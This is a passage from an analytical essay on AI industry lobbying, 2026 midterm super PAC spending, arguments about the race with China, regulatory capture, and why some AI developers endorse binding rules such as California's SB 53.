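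International talks might also go differently for AI than for trade. In trade, an industry's lobbies in two countries want opposite things, so they can cancel out. A common limit on race effort could benefit AI developers in both countries by saving them money. If it halved effort in the four-firm contest, each firm's expected profit would rise from 6.25 to 15.6. Chip makers in both countries would lose sales. Each industry's lobbies could therefore push both governments in the same direction.

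### Lobbyists and campaign money

The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry groups hired 85 percent of them, according to figures cited in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024). AI companies and investors also began to spend heavily on campaigns before the November 2026 elections, mainly through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.

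Terpstra (2026) reported in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* that AI groups had spent tens of millions of dollars on the election by the end of September. The best-funded group, Leading the Future, opposed strict regulation of AI, and its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, received $20 million from Anthropic and supported candidates who wanted more safeguards. By late October, a backlash among voters of both parties had led AI super PACs to change their tactics, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

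Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, found that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, adds that anger over data centers helped Democrats in key races. But Democrats won control of Congress, so many of those Republicans might have lost regardless of the super PACs' spending.

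*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the cryptocurrency and AI industries' combined election spending at $250 million. About $170 million of this came from crypto, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI. By the morning after the vote, the side these groups supported had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a declared winner, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Much of the money on the losing side was spent on crypto's most expensive defeat, a $64 million campaign in Ohio, so the combined record is a poor measure of how AI money performed.

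Win rates can also overstate a group's influence. The main crypto group, Fairshake, advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Grossman and Helpman's model can explain why lobbies give money to candidates who are certain to win, because lobbies in the model pay to influence what politicians do in office rather than who wins. White similarly describes the spending on safe seats as a reward for loyalty to the industry. She also argues that much of the industry's power comes from lawmakers' fear that it will fund their opponents. The model leaves out such threats because its lobbies can only offer payments. When a threat works, the lobby doesn't have to spend the money, which could help explain why contributions look so small beside the policies at stake.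 The defeats of 2026 should make lawmakers less afraid of these threats.

The results also fit what Gawande and colleagues found about informed voters. Many people knew about the data center planned near their town, while few follow the tariff on steel pipe. Companies will probably get their way more easily on technical questions, such as how a law defines a frontier model.

### Arguments about China

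In February 2025, the White House asked for advice on a national AI plan, and OpenAI and Google replied in March. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030," and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Both companies asked for federal rules that would override state AI laws. Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The moratorium's supporters said the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

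*Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country can make itself safer by dropping AI safeguards to get ahead. It argues that this belief rests on three false assumptions. The first is that a lead lasts, but the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. The second is that regulation slows innovation, but clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The third is that speed brings more security than oversight does. The article argues that the belief persists because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

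The case against the first two assumptions is weaker than it looks. A small gap between countries is a reason not to expect a lasting lead, but it also means a country that slows down will fall behind sooner. In the studies of carbon permits, firms opened more of their new subsidiaries in places without a permit scheme, so investment doesn't always move toward regulated markets. The argument about security is stronger because, in the contest model, two states race to an outcome that is worse for both, even when each correctly predicts what its rival will do.

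Leakage is a real problem, even though companies have an interest in saying so. A state law that restrained only American developers could shift some of the race abroad. But the companies used this argument against state laws in general, including many that do nothing to help foreign developers, such as rules on how landlords or employers use AI. Officials can test such claims by asking which foreign firm would benefit from a particular rule, and by how much.

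It is also hard to tell who persuaded whom. Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry in February 2025, a month before the companies sent their replies, so the companies may have been telling the administration what it already believed.

### Capture and expertise

Lancieri and colleagues expect regulatory capture to shape AI rules in several countries. Wei and colleagues define capture as policy that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest, so not all industry influence counts. In the older theory of capture, established companies sought strict rules to keep newcomers out. The definition from Wei and colleagues also covers cases where companies get rules weakened or prevent them.

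In one of the first studies of regulatory capture in AI, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts from universities, government and civil society. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss and how they measure them. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy to legislators, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine said companies controlled information that officials needed. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that put too much weight on some goals.

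The interviews record what experts believed in 2024, before the large campaign groups existed, and none of the experts represented industry. They can't show how often influence changed a law, but they suggest that a model in which companies only offer money misses the most common methods. Control over information would matter even if a government took no contributions.

Companies can fairly reply that officials need the information lobbyists give them. Developers know best what their unreleased models can do, and a government that refused to listen would write worse rules. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, told the government about the weaknesses they had found in encryption. Wei and colleagues agree that industry participation is essential, especially in a field this technical.

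A company chooses what to report to officials. If it says that a safety test would delay its model by six months, officials with no experts of their own can only believe it or guess. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend building technical skill within government and funding researchers who don't depend on industry. Officials can also learn from companies with opposite interests, though not when the whole industry wants the same thing. For example, Nvidia and a developer that favors export controls each have reason to point out flaws in the other's case.

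### When companies ask for rules

Some developers have asked for binding regulation. Sam Altman proposed licenses for powerful models when he testified to the US Senate in 2023, and Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025. Such requests may be sincere as well as profitable, since firms can gain from a common rule that relieves the pressure to race. Skeptics suspect that large companies want rules that would burden smaller ones.

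The design of a rule offers some evidence about which explanation is right. A license that costs every developer the same amount burdens small ones most, so an established company might support it to keep out competitors. SB 53 puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That threshold included the largest AI companies and spared most start-ups, so the law is a poor way to keep newcomers out. A company can support regulation in principle without giving anything up, so officials can also watch what it does when lawmakers turn its general proposal into a bill with penalties.
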